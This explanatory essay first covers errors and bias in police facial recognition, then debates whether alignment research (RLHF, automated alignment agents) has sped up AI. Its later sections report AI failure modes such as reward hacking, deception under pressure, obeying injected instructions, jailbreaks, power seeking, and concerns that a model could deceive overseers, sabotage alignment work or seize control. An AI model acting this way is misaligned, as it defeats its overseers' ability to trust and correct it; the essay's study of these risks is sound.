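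Operators may choose the wrong threshold or none at all. Amazon objected that the ACLU's test of its software on members of Congress, which Samudzi cites, used the default confidence setting of 80 per cent rather than the 99 per cent the company recommended for police work. The ACLU replied that a product with a dangerous default and little guidance was itself a hazard. The test showed what a busy police department might get by leaving the settings alone, though not how well the software could perform.

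Officers can also search with pictures that no test was designed to cover. The Federation describes a detective whose surveillance image of a suspect was too poor to produce any result. He thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead.

Finally, a person has to decide what the result means. The usual safeguard is to have a human check every match. The Federation disputes a commentator's claim that such protocols are "stunningly easy" to design, because the software tends to err on hard cases, where people err too. Most people also recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others, so a human reviewer may repeat the software's bias. In some experiments, combining a person's judgement with the software's was less accurate than using the software alone.

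Eyewitness identification is also a weaker check than it appears. The software searches millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's, so a witness who picks one of them out of a line-up may be confirming only that the two people look alike. New York's police have a detailed protocol that requires a specialist unit to review each match and treat it only as a lead. They still arrested Trevis Williams after the software returned him as a possible match and the victim picked him from a line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

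### Limiting use and making it fairer

Some reformists gather evidence of error to restrict what police and companies may do. Their best example is Williams's settlement with Detroit, which the ACLU announced in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. Detroit's police must now find independent evidence before they place someone identified by the software in a line-up, the step that went wrong in his case. According to Fortune (2024), they also agreed to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they had used the software, and to tell a prosecutor if they found an arrest made without independent evidence.

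Courts and regulators have also acted on errors. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue the detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud, and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The man had shown that he was not at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Because of false alerts, staff had followed, expelled and searched customers, and those searched included an 11-year-old girl. The false alerts were more frequent in shops serving mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Evidence of error also contributed to several city bans and company halts on facial recognition.

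Someone can push for these limits while hoping for abolition. Nathan Freed Wessler, one of Williams's lawyers, told KVRR that the ACLU thinks police should not use the software at all, but need stronger policies if they do.

Other reformists expect police to keep using the software and want its use to do less harm. They want better algorithms, which reduce e, the error rate in the formula for total harm, and rules on how police handle a match, which reduce a, the harm of each error. A false match does an innocent person little harm if a detective checks an alibi and moves on, but a great deal if the detective goes straight to a judge. The Federation regards rules as the quicker remedy, and suggests minimum standards for image quality, trained operators, audit trails and disclosure to the defence. But rules only help if they are enforced. Detroit's police had already changed their policy because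 of Williams when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in which footage showed a woman who was not pregnant. Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023) reports that the chief blamed investigative lapses and not the software.

These reformists can also point to benefits that depend on accuracy. The Federation reports that police in New Delhi used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and that American child-protection workers use it to find victims of sex trafficking. Failing to identify a missing child is a serious harm, so fewer errors are better in such cases.

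Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) uses prison architecture to illustrate a more general defence of harm reduction. If conscientious architects refuse to design prisons, people who care less about prisoners may design them instead. The same could happen if everyone who worried about surveillance stopped working on facial recognition. The essay ends up favouring refusal, at least where surveillance affects the poor and marginalised most. But refusal protects suspects only if it leads to less use of facial recognition, whereas reducing false matches helps some suspects even if the number of searches stays the same.

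### Would accurate software leave police less discretion?

Jane Bambauer, a law professor, argues that accurate facial recognition can leave less to police discretion than eyewitnesses do. Without the software, police would still make arrests, relying on witnesses, rough descriptions and their own suspicions. A description such as "young Black man in a dark hoodie" fits many people, and an officer can choose which of them to stop. An accurate match points to one man and gives the officer no reason to stop the others. On this view, Samudzi's complaint that police arrest Black people for "fitting the description" is a reason to want software that works on Black faces.

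Research on human error supports the comparison. Some studies find that current algorithms recognise faces better than the typical person does, and police can influence a witness more easily than they can influence a similarity score. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard after police, as they later admitted, steered the guard towards identifying him. But the software had first suggested Gatlin, from a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face. Bambauer's argument therefore applies only if the software is accurate with the pictures police actually have and a match replaces a weak identification instead of prompting one.

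Even if facial recognition made no errors, police would still decide which offences to investigate, where to put cameras and which warrants to pursue. Gizmodo gives the example of Ferguson, Missouri, where Black people were 67 per cent of the population but 85 per cent of the drivers police stopped. Police there treated fines as a source of revenue and issued arrest warrants for missed payments. Software that recognised every driver correctly would have found the people named in those warrants, and most of the burden would still have fallen on Black residents. Brian Brackeen, then the head of Kairos, accepted that technical bias had technical solutions, but refused to sell to police because the software would magnify whatever bias they already had.

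A reformist can try to restrict that choice by law. Maryland lets police run searches with the software only for specified serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require a warrant. Such laws would keep police from using the software to collect unpaid fines, but officers would still decide which serious crimes and suspects to pursue first.

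## The case that alignment research has fed the danger it meant to reduce

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, published on 23 August 2026, is a history of how alignment researchers helped to build the systems they feared. He says that at OpenAI he was no better than his colleagues at criticising the company. He argues that "alignment research" came to include so much product development that the label no longer identifies work that is good for the world.

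To judge whether a project advances alignment faster than capabilities, a researcher has to guess what would have happened without it. Ngo thinks there are so many plausible guesses that people can usually find one that favours the project they already wanted to do, especially if it brings money or prestige. In a comment below the essay, he describes how the justifications became less direct. Some early work tackled the hard parts of alignment directly. Paul Christiano then presented his work on RLHF at OpenAI as a step towards such work, and Dario Amodei presented bigger language models as a way to help research like Christiano's. Each project was further from the original problem and harder to distinguish from what a company would do anyway.

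### OpenAI and the road to ChatGPT

Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing several proposals for scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Christiano hoped to combine many systems that imitate humans into one that was more capable but still safe. Geoffrey Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In practice, Ngo writes, the researchers mostly built RLHF. They first used it to teach simple behaviours to agents in toy environments, then applied it to language models, ending with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. He thinks very little of this engineering would have been different if the aim had been to advance capabilities.

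Meanwhile, Amodei led the effort to build larger models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI. Ngo found no public criticism of the company by Christiano from those years, and thinks Christiano's good reputation therefore lent support to plans he disagreed with.

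In 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and this persuaded several alignment researchers to join the project. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time recalls telling everyone involved that the argument was bad. ChatGPT succeeded WebGPT, and a member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF tuning but dropped the browsing, which had been unreliable. Christiano maintains that RLHF made little difference to ChatGPT's effect on the world.

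Ngo does not recall how the team justified the launch in terms of safety, and supposes they thought somebody else would release a chatbot if they did not. The most likely groups to do so were DeepMind and Anthropic, where other researchers worried about AI were building similar systems and could say the same of OpenAI. Each group's excuse may have been true, but together they could have chosen to wait. It is less clear how long they could have delayed a release, since one commenter points out that Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on regardless.

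### DeepMind changes course

DeepMind's leaders thought human-level AI would need a body, if only a simulated one, so in 2018 and 2019 the few people there working on language were mostly teaching virtual characters to follow instructions. The company paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models.

Irving moved to DeepMind from OpenAI and argued that text already contained much of what people had learned from living in the world. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which says Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind". In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot tuned with RLHF, which DeepMind presented in a paper on improving alignment. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said, "You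 needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." According to Ngo, Sparrow was important for Gemini, the company's later line of commercial models.

Irving's arrival at DeepMind is the clearest case of an alignment researcher changing what a company built. DeepMind had the money and staff to build language models but had not made them a priority until he came. It might have done so a little later anyway, once ChatGPT had shown their value. OpenAI would probably have scaled up its models without Christiano, who opposed doing so.

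Irving has since explained why he left industry for a government institute. He says safety work in the companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He still believes the benefits outweigh the risks in many cases, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

### Anthropic and the assistant as a laboratory

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Its first paper described a general-purpose language assistant as "a laboratory for alignment" and aimed to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The paper argued that earlier alignment research had been speculative or confined to narrow systems, and that language models were now capable enough to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that Anthropic had no such assistant to align and had to create one first. The result was the predecessor of Claude, the product on which the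 company built its business.

A second paper described training the assistant with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. Ngo says that Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, another leading alignment researcher, had defended RLHF as a first step towards better oversight, but that the next step never really came. Anthropic instead had AI do more and more of the checking, starting with a method that replaced human ratings with a model's. Ngo suspects the company now relies on AI help too widely to know whether its current models are deceiving it.

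He does give Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Amodei said in an interview that the company had a usable chatbot first and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. If so, Anthropic delayed the race very little, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT and won the public's attention. One commenter wishes Anthropic had gone first and won the users who never try a second chatbot. Another thinks the public and politicians would then have taken the company more seriously, but leaves open whether the world would have been better off.

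### What the record supports about motives

The papers, products and job changes in this history are mostly public, and the companies described much of the work as alignment. Other details, such as who opposed which plan inside OpenAI, come from memory or private conversations. Ngo infers the motives. He believes many of the safety arguments were rationalisations, and says he deliberately does not take people's stated reasons at face value.

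Some of these inferences are weak. People at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path than the company's usual approach, which relied on reinforcement learning. Ngo finds it suspicious that alignment researchers then applied reinforcement learning to language models. But someone could reasonably fear an agent that learned everything by trial and error in a simulated world, and worry much less about using the same technique to adjust a model that had already learned from human writing.

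In another case, Ngo had to withdraw a claim. He had cited the publication of a well-known paper showing how language models improve with scale as evidence that Amodei, its senior researcher, would not hold back even research that directly sped up the field. Commenters replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo also softened his view of RLHF a little after learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had praised an early paper on it. That made it more plausible that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

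Ngo's evidence about himself is better. He says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Ngo does not claim to know whether the acceleration did harm overall, so one commenter asked how he could tell that the researchers had reasoned badly. Most of them accepted that speeding up AI was a drawback but thought the benefits outweighed it. To show they were wrong by their own standards, a critic would have to estimate both. Ngo answers that nobody can estimate them reliably, and that people should therefore treat such arguments as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for instance by publicly criticising an employer. This rule would also apply to critics, because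 anyone who says that RLHF left the world less time to prepare is making a claim about what would have happened without it.

### Why companies adopt alignment methods

A more general argument is that alignment research can speed up AI development whatever anyone's motives are. If researchers find a better way to make an AI system do what someone wants, a company can use it to make a product that customers prefer. Its engineers can also use it to improve the coding tools with which they build the next model. Research on what happens inside a model may reveal deception, but it may also reveal inefficiencies that engineers can remove. Even a perfectly truthful model would give truthful help to somebody building a dangerous one. Whether a technique makes people safer therefore depends on who uses it and how. Someone can accept this argument and still welcome faster releases because they think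 the public should see what AI can do while it is relatively weak.

Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, accepts much of this. In a reply to Ngo, he calls it "basically inevitable" that progress on alignment speeds up commercialisation, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He does not conclude that the work was harmful, and asks for a more careful account of the good it did.

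Some quantitative evidence suggests that safety and capability overlap. One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, a study of the tests used to measure AI safety, reported in another comment on the essay that scores on about half of the tests closely tracked general capability. These included tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. A company can report progress in safety on such a test merely by building a more capable model. The figures do not show that safety research caused the gains in capability. The other half of the tests show that researchers can measure kinds of safety that do not improve simply because a model becomes more capable.

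### Remmelt Ellen's case against working inside the companies

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argued that safety researchers should not work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Ellen thinks they cannot catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Ellen also argued that safety researchers' techniques help turn models into products, and that a colleague who hears about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it.

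Ellen also expects competition to change safety researchers' jobs. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, OpenAI formed a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. Someone hired to work on safety may have to work on something else or be fired. A company that looks serious about safety also finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers, so even a safety technique that never worked could speed up development by improving the company's reputation.

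The case depends heavily on Ellen's claim that safety researchers cannot catch up. If she is right, their work has little benefit to offset its harm. If they have a fair chance of making a dangerous system safe, some acceleration may be justified, and Ellen's other points become reasons for caution about particular jobs.

Commenters objected that if one person refused a job, the company would hire someone who cared less about safety. Ellen replied that if a whole community refused such jobs, it would also withdraw its endorsement. Ellen wanted 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, to stop listing jobs at the three companies. It declined, saying that even a role outside safety could be the best step for some of its readers. The two sides seem to differ on how easily the companies can replace people. A mass refusal would hurt the companies if talented idealists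 are scarce enough for a good reputation to matter in recruiting them, but if such people are plentiful, it would mostly remove cautious people from the companies.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

Ngo is especially worried about attempts to automate alignment research. A model that can think of experiments, run them and interpret the results can do the same for any branch of AI. He suggests that if companies had tried this a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Alignment research would then have advanced capabilities again.

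The companies are trying to automate alignment research because AI already speeds up work on capabilities. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) observes that frontier models now help to develop their successors, and asks whether they could help alignment researchers as much. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues say that the field has far more promising ideas than people to test them.

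In a larger study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score, shared it with the other agents and tried again.

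Each test score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, so a model that improved from 50 to 90 per cent scored 80 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. They rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

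| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States a known falsehood under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group change what it writes | 60% |
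| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while each winning method was usually the best of 150 or more attempts. Giving the agents a human's idea to start from did not improve their results.

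Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full procedure closed 72 per cent in the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it may one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

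These results suggest that automation is useful for failures that people already know how to measure. They also lend some support to Ngo's worry, because little in the agents' routine is specific to alignment, and a company could presumably replace the safety tests with programming or mathematics tests. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Serious alignment failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, and an agent that needs days for each experiment cannot try hundreds of ideas.

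But the study used models that Anthropic had already built. Using such a model for alignment research doesn't necessarily make the next one better at research. Ngo's argument is stronger when a company trains a model specifically to be a better alignment researcher, since the skills it gains will also be useful for capabilities research.

### When safety slows only the careful

Another argument that alignment research can backfire, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, relies on nearly the opposite mechanism: safety measures slow down the companies that adopt them. If researchers show that models need more testing before release but no law requires the tests, careful companies adopt them and slow down while reckless ones carry on. The reckless companies' better models then attract more investment and help build still better models, so their lead grows, and more safety research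 leaves the most dangerous company in front. In an invented example, two companies start level, and the reckless one improves its models by 25 per cent a quarter while the other, held up by testing, manages 20 per cent. After two years the reckless company is nearly 40 per cent ahead.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that caution hurts a company's business. Sometimes it does. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, and after it sought limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and it lost government business as a result. But a company that releases a badly behaved model may lose customers or face lawsuits, so even a reckless competitor has reasons to do some safety work.

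A single technique can hardly do both kinds of harm to the same company at once. If it makes a model more profitable, reckless companies will want it too, and careful ones won't fall behind by using it. A technique that only costs money won't speed up the company that pays for it. But "safety work" covers both sorts of technique. RLHF made models easier to sell, and all three companies in Ngo's history adopted it, so a law requiring it would have changed very little. Delaying a release or turning down a contract is a burden that competitors can avoid unless a law makes them bear it too.

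The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found are closer to RLHF in this respect. The study discarded methods that measurably weakened the model, and the winning methods were cheap. A reckless company would have little reason to refuse them, so they are unlikely to hold back only careful companies. Some, such as protection against hidden instructions, would also help a company sell AI agents sooner.

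A commenter called Raemon, replying to Marks under Ngo's essay, argues that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless, and that researchers should concentrate on problems companies would neglect. The argument is that companies will eventually fix problems that they can see and that cost them money. Solving those problems early brings the next generation of models sooner and leaves less time for problems that no customer has noticed. Another commenter points out that a problem may be obvious enough for a company to spend money on it without being alarming enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. If companies would otherwise release the next model with the problem half solved, solving it early could still prevent harm.

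## The case for doing alignment research all the same

Paul Christiano wrote the fullest defence of the early work on RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published about two months after ChatGPT, he still stood by his reasons for working on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had never expected RLHF to be enough to align a very capable system, but he thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make progress on the problems that worried them more.

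### Building the simple version first

In RLHF, developers usually collect a limited number of human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to tune the main model. Christiano expected this method to run into problems as models grew more capable. People may misjudge work they do not understand, and a model might behave well throughout training and then turn on its overseers too fast for them to react. He hoped to study remedies, such as giving the human judges AI assistants. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might eventually fail.

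Once RLHF existed, researchers could test their fears about it. If someone warned that it would teach models to mislead their judges, a colleague could train a model with RLHF and check whether it did. Christiano thought the safety community was taking weak arguments about future failures too seriously, and that some earlier alignment research had gone into problems that RLHF solves.

Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who replied to *What just happened?*, adds that RLHF gives researchers a baseline for judging other methods. If they had skipped it and gone straight to Irving's proposal for debate between AI systems, and the resulting model had behaved well, they could not have told whether the debate had helped or whether human judgements alone would have worked as well. Ngo answers that researchers learn very little by asking only whether a method works. He would like them to study debate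 as Darwin studied birds and beetles, with an interest in details that other people found mundane.

Christiano also expected later alignment methods to reuse parts of RLHF. In debate and several other proposals, a model has to learn from an overseer whose time is expensive, and RLHF provided a way to do that. Building it would also give alignment researchers practice in turning theory into working systems. If they avoided everything that might make AI more useful, there might be no one among them who knew how to implement their ideas when they needed to. Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano thought some were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers could get there in small steps.

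In the comments below his essay, Christiano says the objection to this case he finds most compelling is that alignment researchers could have left RLHF to somebody else and spent those years on ideas better suited to small models. His reason is that most of the follow-up work did not go well with models the size of GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

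Oliver Habryka, a critic of the RLHF work, remembers its defenders telling him that it might well not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the later excuse that somebody else would have done it. Christiano says he always thought RLHF would eventually be developed, and that doing it early let safety researchers start sooner on the next step. This position is consistent, but the value of the work then depends on what researchers did with the extra time. If they brought RLHF forward by two years, they had two more years to study its failures, but companies also got easier-to-use models two years sooner. Christiano thinks the companies gained little, because RLHF was not yet important commercially. His admission about model size suggests that the safety researchers also gained less than he had hoped.

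He says each RLHF project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, because work on RLHF is not automatically alignment research or good for the world. He favours projects that get correct answers from models on questions their human judges cannot check, or that deal with models whose answers seem to leave out information they have. He accepts that if training on human judgements cannot work, most of the benefits he claims are not real. He doubts that the approach is hopeless, because almost all the arguments against it apply to systems more capable than humans, and nobody knows how much more capable they would have to be.

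### The benefits that Marks counts

Marks says he would have made many of the choices that Ngo's history describes Christiano making, and that if those choices left the world worse off, he should change what he works on. He does not plan to argue that this time will be different. But he thinks Ngo assumed the benefits were close to zero.

Marks describes ways in which things could be worse. Today's models could do serious damage, and he thinks they mostly don't because they refrain from it, with some help from safeguards. They write out a rough version of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can easily monitor. They are also useful for work that is hard to score, such as investigating another model's behaviour or helping with alignment training. Companies might instead have built models that were very good at making money or attracting users but useless for safety research.

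Ngo agrees that many things have gone much better than expected, but thinks the field mostly "got lucky". A good result does not show that the strategy behind it was good. Marks accepts that telling luck from achievement is important.

Alignment research has a strong claim to credit for the models' restraint, because developers had to train that into them. It is harder to say how much credit it deserves for the readable reasoning. Marks thinks all three benefits probably owe a lot to the choice of language models over other routes to advanced AI, and Irving helped persuade DeepMind to make that choice. If his influence was decisive, alignment researchers deserve some credit for the readable reasoning and some blame for the acceleration, but they deserve little of either if DeepMind would soon have changed course without him. One commenter on Ngo's essay calls it "a kind of accounting fraud"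 to claim that the good effects of one's work would not have happened without it but that the bad ones would have.

Whether the safety community has helped alignment also depends on what we compare it with. Some commenters doubt that alignment would be better off if the community had never existed. One of them still suspects that it would be better off if the same people had refused all capabilities work, because many who now build models at Anthropic could have done safety research instead. Both could be true. Marks's list of benefits helps to show that the community was better than nothing, but it is little evidence of whether a stricter community would have done better.

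Marks places some hope in using each generation of models to help make the next one safe. This requires a current model that does not seize control, is capable enough to help, and is unwilling to sabotage the work. Small improvements could then matter a lot, since a model slightly less inclined to sabotage would be more help in aligning its successor. Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a model is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. If so, good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

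### What refusing would achieve

Christiano compares withholding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. This might make sense for someone who only wants lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm taxes do, because everyone has to live with the bad tax code in the meantime. Similarly, keeping AI systems bad at doing what people want might slow their spread, but people would have to use worse systems. He also expects faster progress later to cancel out much of the delay.

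The comparison is most persuasive to people who think that AI, like taxation, will continue in some form. Someone who thinks the next few generations of models could kill everyone cares mainly about how soon they arrive, and might gladly accept clumsy chatbots for a few more years. But keeping chatbots clumsy would help much only if it caused a long delay, and Christiano thinks it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to rely on nobody thinking of RLHF.

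The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, whose title mocks researchers who keep quiet for fear of speeding AI up, extends this argument to other kinds of refusal. A law that slows AI development applies to everyone, or at least to a large group. When individuals withdraw, only the people worried about AI stop working on it. The companies carry on with fewer cautious staff, and alignment researchers lose jobs, computing power and access to the best models. Withdrawal would also weaken campaigns for a pause. A 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war attracted attention largely because famous AI researchers signed it. If everyone who shared their fears had left the field, the remaining experts would tell governments that there was nothing to worry about.

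Some researchers have tried keeping their findings private. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, decided to keep most of its results private, partly for fear that its way of thinking would spread to OpenAI. Someone involved later judged that it had been too cautious about sharing. Ngo praises a researcher known as Janus for not publicising chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first. Janus knew of it more than a year before it became popular. A commenter urged EleutherAI, an open research group, to keep quiet about the same technique, but is unsure that this made any difference and might not do it again.

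Restraint can also hurt the researchers who practise it. Jan Kulveit says his research group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, including giving them space to think, and chose not to write them up. He says nobody gets credit for steps not taken, and for a time the group struggled to keep its staff and find funding. Groups that published such ideas could expect fame and money, so over time the field would tend to fill with people who had not held back.

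A reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues for withholding ideas more selectively. If a researcher has an idea that others will certainly need to discover before they can build a very powerful AI, the researcher can keep it private until somebody else publishes it, and only then discuss the safety work that depends on it. This does little harm if the safety work can wait. For RLHF, waiting would have meant giving up the early start that Christiano valued, though he now thinks that start was worth less than he expected.

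### Staying on good terms with the companies

Safety advocates helped to found the leading AI companies, took jobs in them and went to the same parties as their staff, rather than opposing them as environmental campaigners oppose oil companies. An essay from 2022, before ChatGPT, explained why many of them thought this was sensible. It argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to companies whose leaders could be shamed, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, the lead might pass to Facebook, whose head had called warnings about extinction irresponsible, or to China. On this view, a very powerful system built by a careless developer would be worse than one built a few years sooner by a developer willing to try whatever safety methods existed.

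Staying on good terms with the AI companies also had practical advantages. The companies paid for safety teams and let them study the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or mildly positive about safety, and a campaign against their industry might have turned them against safety. The companies were also willing to discuss common rules on publishing dangerous results, and might even support regulation that held back their smaller competitors.

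This argument assumes that pressure would gain only a few years. The essay acknowledged that a delay of 30 years might allow a revolution in alignment, and that it could then hardly matter who came first. The argument also assumes that the friendly companies would be more cautious than their rivals, though one of them launched ChatGPT a few months after the essay appeared.

People inside the companies have sometimes changed them. A commenter on *What just happened?* who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. After months of internal argument, researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely and the safety team could publish more. The commenter says the arrival of Irving and other safety researchers helped. This shows that they changed what DeepMind would say,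 but it doesn't show that they made its systems safer.

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He says that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that joining the board does not mean he endorses the company's safety practices. A commenter quotes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt the release of a model. Another commenter points out that most of the danger may come earlier, while the company is training a model and using it internally.

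Another former OpenAI researcher resigned from Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers, in protest at Christiano's appointment. The critic argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the two of them, to act with too little integrity. In the discussion that followed, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement in 2021, promising not to disparage the company, and had never addressed this publicly. His new statement about the risks is blunt, but outsiders can't easily tell what else a board member would say if he were free to.

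Marks also thinks that taking a job at an AI company to put political pressure on it is currently a weak plan, partly because staff will lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. He says Anthropic's leaders usually respond to good arguments, so better evidence of risk would help more than another worried employee. He thinks helping a favourite company win is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and he recommends several independent research groups and government institutes instead. He still sees value in safety teams at the companies, and in researchers spending some time on commercial models to learn what works. His defence of alignment research therefore doesn't extend to everyone who works at an AI company for the sake of safety.

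### Engineers who improve weapons targeting

Ngo compares the AI race to the years before the First World War, when each great power had reasonable-sounding grounds for arming itself and together they drifted into disaster. He says that at many of the most important points in the race, someone working in the name of safety can explain fluently why their work calms things down.

Marks replies that the comparison best fits people who want one side to win, such as those who try to speed up Anthropic so that it beats its rivals. He asks himself whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his research, and takes a yes as a sign that he is not doing it for Anthropic's advantage. Some people in a war are more like medics, who wish it would stop but treat the wounded. In a more contentious comparison, which he thinks is closer to the current situation in AI, some engineers work on weapons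 targeting because they hope to spare civilians, knowing that their work will also make their army better at waging war.

Debiasing facial recognition presents the same difficulty. A more accurate missile is less likely to hit the house next door and more likely to hit its target. More accurate facial recognition is less likely to accuse the wrong person and more likely to identify the person police are looking for. Engineers cannot easily produce one effect without the other, and somebody else chooses the target. People who support the war, or trust the police, will welcome both effects. People who think the war is unjust will also count a hit on the intended target as a harm, as Hassein does when police correctly identify a protester.

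Greater accuracy may also lead commanders to order more strikes, including ones they would once have rejected as too dangerous for bystanders. For example, if better targeting cut the average number of civilians killed per strike from four to two, but commanders ordered 250 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths would rise from 400 to 500.

Marks uses the comparison to show that someone can deplore a race and still do worthwhile work to reduce its harms. Ngo likes the comparison but draws a different lesson from it. Marks had admitted that he now publishes less of his research than he used to. Some of it is routine or reveals how Anthropic trains its models. Some makes the models more commercially valuable, and to publish that he would have to argue with colleagues who want to stay ahead of competitors. Ngo expects a targeting engineer would have similar trouble publishing. If an army keeps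 its safer missiles secret, the engineer has strengthened one side, whether or not that was the aim, and civilians on the other side's battlefields don't benefit.

Ngo then extends the story to a group that, in 1905, foresees a terrible war and wants to prevent it. Its members talk so much about the power of modern weapons that several governments set up new research departments. Some of its leaders join these departments and design weapons so precise that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Young people who want to prevent the war now go into weapons targeting by default, reasoning that each small improvement spares civilians. Ngo says such a group is dead as a force for peace and can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are rationalising or lying. It first has to gather enough people willing to admit what went wrong.

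Marks took this to mean that even good research can do harm by making the name "AI safety" more respectable, because companies use that name to recruit people for other work. He found the argument reasonable, but he prefers to write about subjects he knows well and avoids publicly denouncing or cheering for groups. Ngo said the name was only part of the problem. He was more concerned that people were judging their own work by a kind of reasoning that is easily corrupted.

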